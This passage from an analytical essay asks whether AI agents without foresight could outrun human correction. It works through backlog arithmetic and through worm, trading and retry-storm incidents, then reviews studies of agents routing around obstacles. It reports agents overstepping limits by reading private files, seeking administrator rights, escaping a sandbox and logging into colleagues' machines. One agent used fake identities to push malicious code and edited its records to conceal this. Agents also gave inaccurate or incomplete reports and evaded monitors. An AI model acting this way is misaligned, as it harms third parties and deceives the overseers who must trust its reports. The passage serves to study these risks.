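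Breaches arrive unevenly, and a team can't use a quiet Monday to close breaches that will happen on Tuesday. To keep the backlog from drifting upwards, the team's capacity has to be somewhat above the average rate of breaches.

The capacity *c* may also fall just when people need it most. *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* (Woods, 2025) summarises a re-analysis of eighteen aviation incidents and accidents. Too many alerts could hide the cues that flight crews needed to diagnose a fault, and misbehaving automation could itself speed up events. These cases can't show how much capacity a computer security team would lose, but if something similar applies, a team that can normally close 110 breaches a day might close only 90 during a bad week. If 100 arrived each day, the team would fall behind, and the growing pile of alerts could slow it further.

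### One cause or a hundred

The formula is most likely to mislead when breaches share a cause, because it counts each one as a separate job. Suppose 90 of the day's 100 breaches used the same badly configured backup server. If an engineer corrects the configuration, which is a common-cause fix, 10 breaches a day remain, and a team that can close 20 a day can more than keep up.

The fix works well even if it comes late. If the team finds the backup server only on day 30, and 90 percent of its 2,400 open breaches stem from that server, repairing it closes 2,160. Clearing the other 240 takes another 24 days, because the team closes 20 a day while 10 new ones arrive. Without a shared cause, the team would never have caught up while the agents were running.

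Closing the hole doesn't repair the damage agents did after they came through it. If they used the backup server to overwrite files at 2,160 offices, somebody still has to restore the files at each one. Human correction includes that work, so in such a case a backlog of damage would remain even after people had closed nearly all the holes.

The agents will also still make a million attempts a day, and with the backup server closed to them, some of those attempts will go to the nearest route still open. The team can handle 10 more breaches a day, one ninth of the 90 it has just prevented, before it falls behind again. If the rerouted attempts cause more than 10, the team will need to find another common cause, and then perhaps another.

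It's hard to say in general which effect is stronger. A careful engineer who finds one open backup server will probably check the other servers too, and so close the nearest alternatives before any agent gets to them. The programmers in Arbital's story do badly because they forbid heroin and wait to see what comes next.

### Ten thousand copies of one agent

Agents that run on the same model are likely to try similar things, so their attempts probably aren't independent. In the extreme case, all 10,000 agents try the same 100 things in the same order.

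If all the copies are trying to get into one system, having more of them doesn't raise the chance of a breach. Their million attempts a day are the same 100 attempts, each made 10,000 times, so the chance of a breach that day is 1 percent. Independent agents making a million attempts would be practically certain to get in. Multiplying the number of agents by the number of attempts each one makes and putting the result into the first formula may therefore greatly exaggerate the danger.

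Suppose instead that each agent works for a different customer and all the customers have identical systems, so an attempt that works on one system works on all 10,000. Nothing happens on about 99 days in 100, so the team sees months of calm and then 10,000 breaches at once. The average is still about 100 breaches a day, because an average doesn't depend on whether the attempts are independent.

Such a day might be easier for the team to handle than the steady 100, since all the breaches have one cause and one fix will close them. It might also be much worse if the damage becomes serious only when many places fail together, as when every hospital in a region loses its records on the same morning. Independent failures would almost never coincide like that. The timing matters little for damage that people can repair office by office.

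Real agents presumably fall somewhere between the extremes. They work on different tasks with different files, and language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so two copies don't always try the same thing.

A shared cause can also undermine the defences. The figure of 1 in 10,000 might come from two checks that each miss 1 attempt in 100. Multiplying the two rates is correct only if the checks fail independently. If both rely on the same out-of-date list of accounts, everything that gets past one gets past the other, *p* is really 1 in 100, and the agents in the example commit 10,000 breaches a day. The aviation study that Woods summarises similarly found that complex automation could hide connections between backup systems, so that systems meant to be independent could fail together.

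### When the routes run out or the agents stop

A constant *p* implies that breaches never stop, but a company's systems may contain only a limited number of ways around its restrictions. Suppose there are 500, and the agents find them all in the first five days. If the team closes 20 a day, it has 400 left at the end of day five. No new ones appear, so it closes the last on day 25.

Agents that never look ahead can outrun human correction if new routes around a block appear faster than people close them. In a company, new routes appear when people install software, open accounts or share folders and then forget about them. If this creates 5 new routes a day, a team that closes 20 a day will eventually close them all, but if it creates 30, the team won't. More agents will find the routes sooner, but the number of agents hardly matters in the long run because they can only find routes that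 exist.

People may also be able to stop every agent at once. If all 10,000 use the model through one company's account, somebody can suspend the account. This brings *N* to zero, so the formula gives no new breaches for any *p*. Breaches continue until then, and at 100 a day, about 33 would occur if someone took eight hours to notice the problem and decide to suspend the account.

Reactive agents don't prepare for the switch, so it should remain usable for longer than it would against agents that expected it. But as with the charm that Wiener's apprentice needed, somebody has to know how to use the switch and realise when it's time. A company that runs its payroll, deliveries and customer service through these agents may hesitate to suspend the account over a few dozen minor breaches. Using the switch also doesn't clear the existing backlog.

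### Agents that multiply

So far *N* has been fixed, but some agents can start others. An agent that copies itself because it expects to be shut down is practising anticipatory prevention, but an agent can also copy itself simply because it is stuck. Suppose the sales agent still doesn't have its file after an hour and starts a helper with the same instructions. The helper is refused the file too, so an hour later both are stuck and each starts another helper.

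If the number of agents starts at one and doubles every hour, there will be about 16.8 million after 24 hours, half of them started in the final hour. If the company responds after 12 hours instead of 24, there will be only 4,096. Halving the response time thus reduces the number of agents by a factor of about 4,000, whereas with a fixed number of agents it would only halve the number of breaches. Real response times would have to be measured.

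The agents would probably run out of computing hardware before their number reached 16.8 million. If the company has 50,000 machines and each can run one agent, the growth ends during the sixteenth hour. Large language models also need expensive processors, which are much scarcer than ordinary computers. The agents might avoid this limit if they were small programs that sent requests to a model running elsewhere, but then whoever runs the model could cut them all off by refusing the requests.

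A team that removes 20 agents a day cannot keep up with a population that doubles every hour. A program that removes a fixed share of the agents every hour has a much better chance. If it removes 40 percent after each doubling, the population grows by a factor of 1.2 an hour, and one agent becomes about 80 in 24 hours. If it removes more than half, say 60 percent, the population shrinks. The program has to recognise the copies, which is easier when they are all alike and make no effort to hide.

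### Which assumptions carry the conclusion

For agents working on separate systems, independence affects the chance of at least one breach and how evenly breaches arrive, but not the average number of breaches.

The argument depends much more on the assumption that breaches have separate causes. Over the long run, a team falls behind if new causes arrive faster than it can fix them, however many breaches each one produces. With 100 breaches a day and time for 20 repairs, the team falls behind only if each cause accounts for fewer than five breaches on average. In the backup server example, 11 causes produced 100 breaches, or about nine each, and the team kept up. New routes also have to keep opening, or agents have to keep finding less obvious ones, at least as fast as people close them. And nobody can have stopped or slowed the agents in the meantime.

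The result also depends on *c* staying small while *N* grows. This is reasonable if people do the repairs by hand, but much less so if they have programs that find and fix faults at close to the agents' speed. If defenders use AI as heavily as everyone else, *c* should grow too, though people would then have to trust the automated repairs.

None of these assumptions requires an agent to anticipate anything. To that extent Wiener was right, and agents that never look ahead could outrun the people correcting them. The arithmetic doesn't show how often this would happen. In the example, if only one of the four numbers changes, it has to change more than fivefold before the backlog shrinks. Hiring is unlikely to achieve that, but limiting attempts or fixing a common cause could.

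A growing backlog may not be dangerous if the team can recognise serious breaches. Suppose 1 breach in 1,000 does serious harm and the rest are as trivial as the sales agent reading an old file in the wrong folder. At 100 breaches a day, a serious one occurs about every ten days. A team that can recognise it will close it the same day and can leave thousands of trivial ones open indefinitely. But if the serious breach looks like all the others and the team picks 20 of the day's 100 at random, there is a four in five chance that the serious one goes into the backlog.

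## Have programs without foresight outrun their operators before?

Real programs much simpler than the imaginary agents in those examples have escaped their operators' control. Worms have copied themselves across networks, and in 2012 a stockbroker's order system placed millions of orders that nobody wanted. Large internet services still have a similar problem when other software keeps repeating failed requests. None of these programs could model a person, let alone predict what one would do. They vary in how well they fit the definition of reactive persistence, and the software that repeats failed requests fits it best.

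### The Morris worm

A worm is a program that copies itself between computers over a network without anyone's help. On 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released one onto the internet, which connected about 60,000 machines at the time. He seems to have wanted it to spread widely and attract little attention.

A worm that keeps copying itself onto the same machine slows the machine down and becomes easier to detect, so Morris made his program check whether a copy was already running. An administrator could then protect a clean machine by having it falsely report an infection. To counter this, Morris had the worm copy itself anyway one time in every seven that a machine reported being infected, according to the federal appeals court that upheld his conviction in 1991.

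He underestimated how often copies would reach the same machine. Suppose other copies contacted an infected machine 70 times in an evening. One in seven contacts added a copy, so the machine would gain ten, each of which would then contact other machines. Many machines were soon too busy running copies of the worm to do anything else. Most accounts say about 6,000 machines were infected, but that was a rough guess.

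The 1988 Morris worm could not anticipate anything, but before releasing it, Morris anticipated that people would try to stop it. The incident is therefore a fair example of harm by a program without foresight, though not of harm without any foresight at all. His precaution also backfired, because the extra copies it produced made the worm so conspicuous.

University programmers took the worm apart, circulated fixes and had most of the network back within days. Unlike Wiener's apprentice, Morris and a friend knew how to stop the program. They had sent out anonymous instructions for killing it on the first night, but the worm had clogged the route and the message arrived too late.

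### Slammer

Slammer, also called Sapphire, is a clearer example because it had no defenses against administrators. It attacked machines running Microsoft's SQL Server database software. Each copy picked an internet address at random, sent it a single packet of 404 bytes, and picked another. If a vulnerable machine received the packet, it began doing the same.

The Slammer worm appeared shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003. In *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) reconstructed its growth from traffic arriving at monitored networks, including an unused one where every packet was suspicious. They estimate that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute. After about three minutes the worm was making more than 55 million infection attempts a second, and within ten minutes it had infected over 90 percent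 of the vulnerable machines. They counted 74,856 infected addresses in the first half hour and think the true total was higher.

A worm needs a little over 16 doublings to spread from one machine to 75,000. At Slammer's rate of one doubling every 8.5 seconds, that would take about two minutes and twenty seconds. Slammer took longer only because its own traffic filled the connections it was spreading through. Code Red, a worm from July 2001, doubled every 37 minutes, so the same growth would have taken ten hours. An administrator who needed an hour to react could still do a lot to limit its spread.

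Many sites began blocking the Slammer worm's packets within about an hour. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *Inside the Slammer Worm*, found that this relieved the congested networks but did nothing to limit the spread, because the worm had reached almost every susceptible machine long before the earliest filter. They saw no conceivable way for administrators to respond to a threat that fast. Microsoft had released a patch about six months earlier, but tens of thousands of machines didn't have it.

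Slammer's traffic knocked out parts of Bank of America's cash-machine network and the terminals that emergency dispatchers in Bellevue, Washington used to enter data, although the program contained no instructions to destroy anything. Airlines also cancelled flights.

The worm was also badly written. Because of two mistakes in its random-number routine, any one copy would cycle through a limited list of addresses and never try the rest. This hardly mattered, because each copy took its starting point from the time since its machine had last restarted, so different copies worked through different lists and together covered the internet. In the earlier example, having 10,000 agents added little because they all tried the same 100 things. Slammer's copies were identical too, but different starting numbers were enough to spread their search across different addresses.

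By the strict definition, though, Slammer wasn't even reactive, because it never registered whether anything had blocked it. Code Red opened a connection to each machine and waited for a reply, while Slammer sent its packet and moved on, which is much of the reason it was so fast. Slammer is closer to James's iron filings than to his frog. It is evidence of what speed and copying can do without intelligence, but not of what happens when a program is blocked and looks for a way round.

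### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a broker whose trading made up about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares in 2011 and 2012. Its trouble came from a piece of its own software that it had stopped using nine years earlier, not from an attack. This account follows the order from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator. Knight consented to the order without admitting or denying the findings.

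Knight's order router took a customer's order and sent smaller orders to the exchanges until it had bought or sold the full amount. Power Peg, an old function in the router, used a running count of the shares traded to determine when to stop. According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), Knight retired Power Peg in 2003 but left the code in place. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without retesting Power Peg, which would now keep sending orders indefinitely if activated.

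In July 2012 Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the same flag, a yes-or-no setting attached to an order, to switch the new code on. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth, and nobody checked. When the market opened on 1 August, 212 parent orders carrying the flag reached the eighth server, where the flag still started Power Peg, and the server sent child orders continuously. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders had been completely filled, but that information never reached the router.

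In about 45 minutes, Knight made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or roughly 1,500 trades a second. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owed another $3.15 billion of shares it had sold but didn't own. Knight lost more than $460 million getting out of these positions, or about $10 million for each minute the orders continued.

Knight's staff had a chance to notice the problem before trading opened at 9:30 that morning. Starting at 8:01, an internal system sent a group of them 97 automatic emails that mentioned the router and an error, "Power Peg disabled". But Knight hadn't designed the messages as alerts, and people generally didn't read them. After the opening, senior staff did see a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Their monitoring program didn't display the limit, couldn't stop the orders, and lagged when trading was heavy.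 The account also collected positions from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where the buildup was coming from.

While the orders kept going out, the technology team tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. They presumably suspected the new code because it had been installed that same week. Removing it left the old code running, so the seven servers began to do what the eighth was doing. The human correction therefore increased *N* in the earlier arithmetic.

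Human correction failed here at its second stage, understanding, because people felt they had to act before they understood the problem. Cutting the router off from the market would have worked without any diagnosis, but Knight had no procedure for when to do that, and the SEC faulted it for the omission. The SEC also criticised how Knight had handled earlier errors. In October 2011, one of its trading desks used leftover test data to quote real prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system without checking whether others could also send bad orders, so it missed the chance for something like a common-cause fix.

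The firm lost its independence when its parent merged with another trading company the following July. Knight also agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

Power Peg is an unusual example of persistence because it met no obstacles. Its orders went through, and it kept sending more because it had no working record of its success. Knight is therefore good evidence that a program with no model of people can do ruinous damage faster than a competent staff can find the cause, but it offers little evidence about how such programs respond to obstacles.

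### When retrying keeps a failure going

Retries are the closest match. One program sends a request to another and, if no answer comes within a set time (the timeout), sends it again. The programmer who wrote this rule expected some requests to get lost, but the program predicts nothing and only responds to the lack of an answer. Brooker (2021), an engineer at Amazon Web Services, points out that retries reduce the errors people see on an ordinary day but can also turn a small outage into a storm of repeated requests.

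Suppose a service can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 800. Each customer's program waits one second for an answer and, if none comes, tries up to three more times. A fault stops the service for two seconds and then disappears.

| Second | New requests | Retries | Total arriving | Handled | Waiting at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (fault) | 800 | 0 | 800 | 0 | 800 |
| 2 (fault) | 800 | 800 | 1,600 | 0 | 2,400 |
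| 3 | 800 | 1,600 | 2,400 | 1,000 | 3,800 |
| 4 | 800 | 2,400 | 3,200 | 1,000 | 6,000 |
| 5 | 800 | 2,400 | 3,200 | 1,000 | 8,200 |

From the third second on, the service works normally. But it handles requests in the order they arrived, and by the time it reaches one, the customer's program has timed out and sent another. Every request therefore fails and triggers three retries, which keeps the load at 3,200. Customers see the same outage as during the fault, even though nothing is broken any more.

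If the fault had lasted only one second, the service would have answered each of the 800 waiting requests just within the time limit, and no retries would have followed.

This happens partly because the service has no way to reserve its capacity for requests that somebody still wants answered. It can handle 1,000 requests a second, which is enough for the 800 that customers need, even with 3,200 arriving. If it emptied the queue and immediately rejected the surplus, using little capacity to do so, it would answer 1,000 requests in time each second, the retries would dwindle and it would recover.

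*Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) named this pattern. A metastable failure begins with a trigger, such as the two-second fault, and a feedback loop keeps it going after the trigger has gone, so it is self-sustaining in the sense defined at the start. The paper's examples are simplified versions of failures at Facebook. It describes such events as outliers that nothing in the past points to and that are much easier to explain afterwards than to predict. Brooker recommends the paper but thinks it overstates its novelty, since control engineering, health care and operations research have long dealt with problems of this kind. He seems to be right, at least in spirit, because the machine in the 1943 paper that overshot a moving light by more on every swing was also in a loop driven by its own corrections.

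A year later, *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) showed how to calculate the load below which a service will always recover once the trigger is gone. This safe load is the service's normal capacity divided by the largest factor by which the loop can multiply the load (and also, if overload slows the service down, by the largest factor of that slowdown). In the example, each request can be attempted four times, so the safe load is 1,000 / 4, or 250 requests a second. At 800 the service is vulnerable, even though it may run for years without trouble. Allowing only one retry would raise the safe load to 500, still below the load of 800. In the paper's own illustration, a service has a capacity of 1,000 and a load of 700. Something temporarily cuts the capacity to 600, retries double the load to 1,400, and the service stays overloaded after its capacity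 returns to 1,000.

Operators choose to run in the vulnerable range because staying below it would leave most of the capacity they pay for unused. For example, a database that can answer 300 requests a second might sit behind a cache, a fast store of recent answers, that handles nine in ten requests. Together they can serve 3,000 requests a second, but if the cache fails, all 3,000 go to the database.

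It can be very hard to tell how close a vulnerable service is to an outage that won't end by itself. Huang and colleagues set up a real database on three machines, sent it about 6,200 write requests a second with up to four retries each, and then cut the main machine's processing power for ten seconds. The database recovered soon after a 78 percent cut, but it never recovered from an 80 percent cut in a test that ran for over eight minutes. The total load reached about 20,000 attempts a second, while useful work fell by roughly 90 percent. The database did recover when the 80 percent cut lasted nine seconds, and also when it lasted ten but the starting load was about 30 percent lower.

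Loops other than retries can do this too. Twitter engineers deliberately put a service under peak load on a busy day. Requests piled up, so the program spent more of its time clearing out used memory, which slowed the requests and made more pile up. The operators cut the load in stages, but the share of requests that succeeded was still falling after the load had returned to its pre-test level. Cutting the load further eventually stopped the fall, but the service didn't return to an acceptable level until they restarted it.

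### How often it happens, and how it ended

Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025) note in *Analyzing Metastable Failures* that failures in large computer systems are common and that engineers have many ways to absorb them, including retries. Metastable failures are rare, but they tend to spread and last. Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and, including the Twitter case, counted 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations, though some were only probable because the reports were vague. At least four of the 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services in the preceding decade were metastable. Retries sustained more than half of the 22 incidents. Where a report gave a duration, four to ten hours was most common, and one outage at IBM lasted over three days.

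Amazon had another such failure in October 2025. According to its public account, two copies of a program that maintains internet addresses for its DynamoDB database interfered with each other late on 19 October, Pacific time. One was running late because it had to keep retrying its updates. The conflict left an address record empty, so software could not find the database in Amazon's Northern Virginia region, on which a good part of the internet depends. Engineers restored the record at 2:25 the next morning.

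That fixed the original fault, but customers still couldn't start new virtual servers. The system that manages the physical machines has to renew a lease on each of them, and many leases had lapsed while it couldn't reach the database. It now tried to renew them all, but there were so many that the attempts timed out before it could finish them, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue. Amazon called this "congestive collapse" and acknowledged that it had no established recovery procedure. At 4:14 its engineers restricted incoming work and began restarting the affected machines, which cleared the queues. All the leases were back by 5:28, three hours after the original fault was fixed, but new servers didn't start normally everywhere until the afternoon.

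Huang and colleagues observe that most engineers first try to fix the trigger, but with a metastable failure that isn't enough. Load shedding, which means deliberately refusing some requests so that others can succeed, worked in over half of the paper's cases. Operators also added machines, restarted servers or lowered the number of retries.

Some lasting repairs made the next failure worse, much as at Knight. In June 2014 an overloaded locking service brought down Amazon's SimpleDB database. The storage servers had retried several times and then stopped. Engineers decided that stopping had been the problem and that servers should keep retrying. About a year later, storage servers in a different Amazon database failed to back off from their retries, which sustained another large outage. At Spotify, engineers investigating a retry storm made their software log more detail whenever a request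 failed. In the next storm, the extra logging meant that each retry required more computing work.

### What made recovery possible

Programs with no model of their operators have outrun them in practice. The Slammer worm spread most of an hour before the fastest human response, and Knight's trading router lost a huge sum while the firm's staff watched its position grow. However, the internet, the stock market and every service in the survey recovered.

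The 22 recoveries are weak statistical evidence. Even if they were a random sample of independent cases, 22 recoveries out of 22 would be compatible, at the usual 95 percent level, with about one failure in eight being permanent. They are not a random sample, since they come mostly from reports by organisations that survived to write them. Yudkowsky's point about critical tries applies here in a mild form. The reasons people recovered these systems are more informative than the count, because one can ask whether the same reasons would hold elsewhere.

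One reason is that a self-sustaining failure may take very little to stop. The loop in the retry example will run forever if left alone, but it ends within moments when somebody drops the queue. The help has to come from outside the loop, though, and sometimes it depends on systems the failure has disrupted. The 1988 worm delayed the instructions for killing it. In one of Huang and colleagues' cases, servers that restarted for maintenance had to catch up on missed work, but the overload they had contributed to left too little capacity to do so.

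Sites could also block Slammer's traffic and lose almost nothing else. Moore and colleagues call the worm an ideal case for filtering. Its packets were easy to recognise, and they all went to port 1434, a numbered entry point that few critical services used. If the worm had used the port for ordinary web pages, blocking that port might have done more harm than the worm. Load shedding is disruptive too, but Spotify can tolerate refusing a third of its listeners for an hour. A hospital network or a power grid may have much less demand that it can safely refuse.

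These failures were easy to notice, partly by luck. Moore and colleagues imagine a worm that stops sending once it has infected every machine it can. If Slammer had spread for only ten minutes, they think, people would have needed hours or days to identify the attack and might never have found many of the infected machines. They have in mind an author who designs the worm to avoid notice, but a program can also go unnoticed by accident. If Knight's router had placed a few hundred unwanted orders a day, the firm might have taken months to find them.

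These programs also didn't destroy what people needed for the repair. Slammer lived only in a machine's memory, so a restart removed it and the patch kept it out. The overloaded databases mostly kept their data, though some losses were permanent, including Knight's money. None of the programs controlled anything that could kill large numbers of people, but the dispatchers' terminals in Bellevue show that a program can reach such systems without anyone intending it.

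The reason least likely to carry over to AI agents is that none of these programs could change its method. Each worked in only one way, so a single repair dealt with every copy and remained effective. The block on port 1434 held against Slammer for as long as administrators kept it in place, because nothing in the worm's 376 bytes of code could pick a different port. Similarly, a retrying program whose requests get no answer sends the same request to the same place. A language-model agent that finds one route blocked can, at least in principle, look for another, as the sales agent did with its colleague's folder.

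## Do today's AI agents retry and route around obstacles?

Today's AI agents often retry and route around obstacles, even ones as small as a missing web page. In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) describe asking an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to open a nonexistent text file on a researcher's website. The agent wrote a program to guess other addresses for the file, tried a web archive, and used a search engine until it was temporarily blocked. It then found the researcher's account on GitHub, where programmers publish code, and collected every text file there. One of these was a well-known set of AI safety test questions, including requests for instructions on making a biological weapon. OpenAI flagged and blocked the account the agent was using, and university administrators and campus security eventually became involved.

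The agent didn't need to foresee any interference to do this. Each thing it tried was a response to the failure of the last.

### Seven harmless errors

That was a trial run. For the study itself, the Cornell University researchers built a test environment that could fake errors in an agent's files and web pages while leaving most of the internet reachable. They gave agents simple tasks, such as summarising a file in two sentences, and ran each task with and without an error. They call it an "accidental meltdown" when an agent responds to a harmless error with unsafe behaviour that nobody tried to provoke. Examples include reading unrelated private files, evading a website's limits and emailing strangers for help (the email tool only simulated sending).

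Unsafe behaviour of medium or high severity occurred in 1,297 of 2,000 runs with an error (about 65 percent) and in one of 406 successful runs without an error. An agent that prepared for obstacles in advance would have done so in the error-free runs too, so this is good evidence that most of the unsafe behaviour is reactive.

The rate depended heavily on the obstacle. These figures leave out 80 runs from a small pilot with Anthropic's Claude.

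| Obstacle | Runs | Runs with unsafe behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| A website refuses because of too many requests | 180 | 91.7% |
| Only an administrator may read the file | 180 | 89.4% |
| The file is missing | 180 | 80.6% |
| The agent lacks permission to read the file | 180 | 80.0% |
| The web page is missing | 840 | 69.5% |
| The web page lacks some of the requested details | 180 | 14.4% |
| A program needs a component that is missing | 180 | 10.6% |

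One possible reason for the low rates in the last two rows is that the agent still had something useful to report. The user with the broken program mostly wanted to know whether it ran, and the agent could tell them it didn't. In the other tasks, an agent that stopped would usually have had nothing to give the user.

Unlike a missing file, the limit on requests and the two restrictions on reading files are rules that somebody might have set on purpose. The agents behaved unsafely in 87 percent of the runs with those three obstacles. However, when an agent lacked permission to read a file, the researchers had left administrator rights available without a password. The result shows that agents will often get around a restriction using access that was left open to them. It doesn't show that they would break through security to do so.

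### How much of this is reactive persistence?

The rate at which agents worked around obstacles is below 65 percent, because the researchers counted any unsafe response to an error, and some of those responses amount to giving up. For example, GPT-5, the model used in nearly half of the runs, responded in different ways when it lacked permission to read a file. In Magentic-One, one of the programs that connect a model to its tools, it sought administrator rights in 14 of 18 runs. In Claw Code, another such program, it did so in only one of 18 runs, but in 12 it advised the user to loosen the computer's security. Both responses count as unsafe, but only seeking administrator rights is a way around the obstacle.

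The missing web page gives a clearer case of an agent stopping almost at once and reporting something it hasn't checked, instead of persisting. In OpenAI's Codex, GPT-5 made 80 false or unsupported claims in 120 runs, for instance about whether the file existed. The Codex runs classed as meltdowns were also 94 percent shorter on average than its runs with the page in place.

The language model that classified the runs, GPT-5.4 mini, also made some mistakes. Human experts agreed with 96.5 percent of its behaviour labels in a sample, but a second model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, agreed with only 82 percent of its meltdown labels. Cutting the headline figure by 18 percent would still leave a little over half of the runs. The errors the agents faced were also simulated and came one at a time, whereas a real computer might produce several at once.

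Across all models, the agents' final reports left out about half of the medium- and high-severity behaviour. An agent can leave something out without predicting how the user would react, so these omissions don't show that the agents were hiding the behaviour. Either way, the sales agent's manager, who reads only the report, wouldn't learn about what it left out.

Jha and colleagues estimated that stopping every run after ten steps would have prevented 20 percent of the meltdowns, but also cut off 11 percent of the successful error-free runs. Stopping after three steps would have prevented 70 percent of the meltdowns and cut off half of the successful runs. Limiting attempts therefore has a bigger drawback here than the earlier arithmetic suggested. A limit on one kind of attempt, such as repeated logins, might work better than a limit on all steps.

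In the Claude pilot, 53 of 80 runs included unsafe behaviour. Half of the runs used a setting that tells the agent to keep working until it reaches its goal, and these had 52 instances of unsafe behaviour, compared with 39 in the other half. In one run with this setting, the agent was looking for a dataset that had never existed. It worked out that something was blocking a single website, wrote this down and stopped. When the setting prompted it to continue, it found a way round the block and saved the method in notes that later sessions could read.

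The persistence in that run came partly from the setting. Saving the method also goes slightly beyond reactive persistence, because the note helps only if the block comes back. The researchers didn't test whether a later agent would use the note.

### OpenAI's long-running model

The model that OpenAI paused in 2026 faced a harder obstacle than a missing page. To post its contest result publicly, it had to find a way out of a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep a program away from outside systems. OpenAI reports that earlier models gave up on posting, while this one kept searching for an hour. The goal came from the contest's instructions, which said to post publicly, and the model followed those instead of its operators' instructions. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that it prepared for the sandbox before running into it.

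OpenAI says the earlier models were less persistent and also that they failed to find a weakness. These are different explanations, because a persistent model that couldn't find a weakness would also have given up eventually.

The monitor that OpenAI added after the pause also alerts the user, who can let the session continue if the alarm is false. To test the safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of internal tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. OpenAI gives no numbers and notes that the model might not repeat the same actions in a replay, so part of the improvement could be chance.

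One of the missed cases closely resembles that of the sales agent in its colleague's folder. The model noticed that a resource it had been using was gone and began logging in to its user's other machines. It also tried to log in to other employees' machines but failed. It had no good reason to do either. In the several weeks since OpenAI restored access, it has seen no serious circumvention and has adjusted the safeguards to interrupt less often.

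### When the way round goes through a person

Some obstacles are people, and an agent can hardly talk its way past a person without some idea of what that person will do. The clearest examples come from the *Incident Report* of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The report covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise in July 2026, in which agents had to find protected data on a simulated network. AISI counted 19 actions on the real internet that went beyond the exercise, spread across 10 runs. Most came from one sustained effort by a single agent.

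That agent, running on Anthropic's Mythos 5, tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created fake identities and used them to press one of the maintainers to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. It also sent people messages and files meant to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run harmful code. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

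These actions involved some anticipation. A fake supporter is useful only if the maintainer is likely to trust other people's opinions, so creating one requires a prediction about the maintainer. The agent edited the record in reaction to a challenge, but in doing so it also anticipated what the next reader would conclude. Its evasion of some of GitHub's network restrictions fits reactive persistence better. AISI's account of how the incident began also fits, since the agent kept looking for a way through a hard task and deception was among the ways it found, though nobody had told it to deceive anyone.

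The conditions were unusual because AISI had allowed internet access, switched off the developers' misuse filters, and not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In a number of runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task without exceeding its scope. The mistake can't be the whole explanation, because agents sometimes exceeded their scope even when they had everything they needed. AISI also can't say when the agent understood that the people were real.

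METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, found similar behaviour when it examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority to finish the task or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no case in which an agent did anything egregious to gain long-term power. The agents were also noticeably weaker at stealth, strategic judgement and modelling adversaries than at engineering.

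All this suggests agents that try to finish the task and have few longer-term plans, but they may still deceive users to finish it. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions. In 25 of them, the agent exceeded its scope and took some step to conceal what it was doing, which makes it hard to call those cases purely reactive. In five, the concealment might have fooled the user even on a closer look. None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case.

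The list can't show how often this happens. METR chose 18 of the cases from its own tests because they were interesting, and took most of the others from what companies had published. It acknowledges that companies may have missed or withheld much worse cases.

METR also concluded that agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without people's knowledge or permission, but couldn't hide a large one from an active investigation or keep it going against a determined effort to shut it down. In a related test, a METR researcher working inside Anthropic played a misbehaving model and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes. Current models have to reason in words to do hard tasks, so a model that planned how to evade a monitor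 would probably leave similar notes.

### Agents that stall, loop or stop early

Many agents deal badly with obstacles of any kind. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) ran 12 recent models on 89 programming tasks, first with no restrictions and then under security rules like those companies use. Nobody told the agents about the rules, so an agent discovered one only when a command failed. The operating system enforced the rules, and an agent couldn't get round them by starting another program.

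Under the strictest rules, every model solved fewer tasks and cost more per task. The share of tasks solved fell least for xAI's Grok 4.5, by 7 percentage points, but its costs rose by 167 percent. Claude Sonnet 5's share fell by 18 points, while its costs rose by only 21 percent. After a refusal, some agents retried, some looked for another route and some gave up. When the rules caused an agent to fail, it had usually run out of time or produced a wrong solution, and it seldom stopped early. At least 82 of the tasks could still be solved within the rules, so looking for another route was often the right response.

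*AgentHeal* (Liu, Sun et al., 2026) tested agents on web tasks in which the requested page was unavailable, for example because it had moved behind a login. Success fell from 89.4 to 43.7 percent, partly because the standard was demanding. An agent had to find a legitimate copy or another version and say which it was, or admit that there was none, and it failed if it broke a site's access rules. Some agents broke those rules, while others accepted a page that merely looked right or spent their whole budget on retries that couldn't work.

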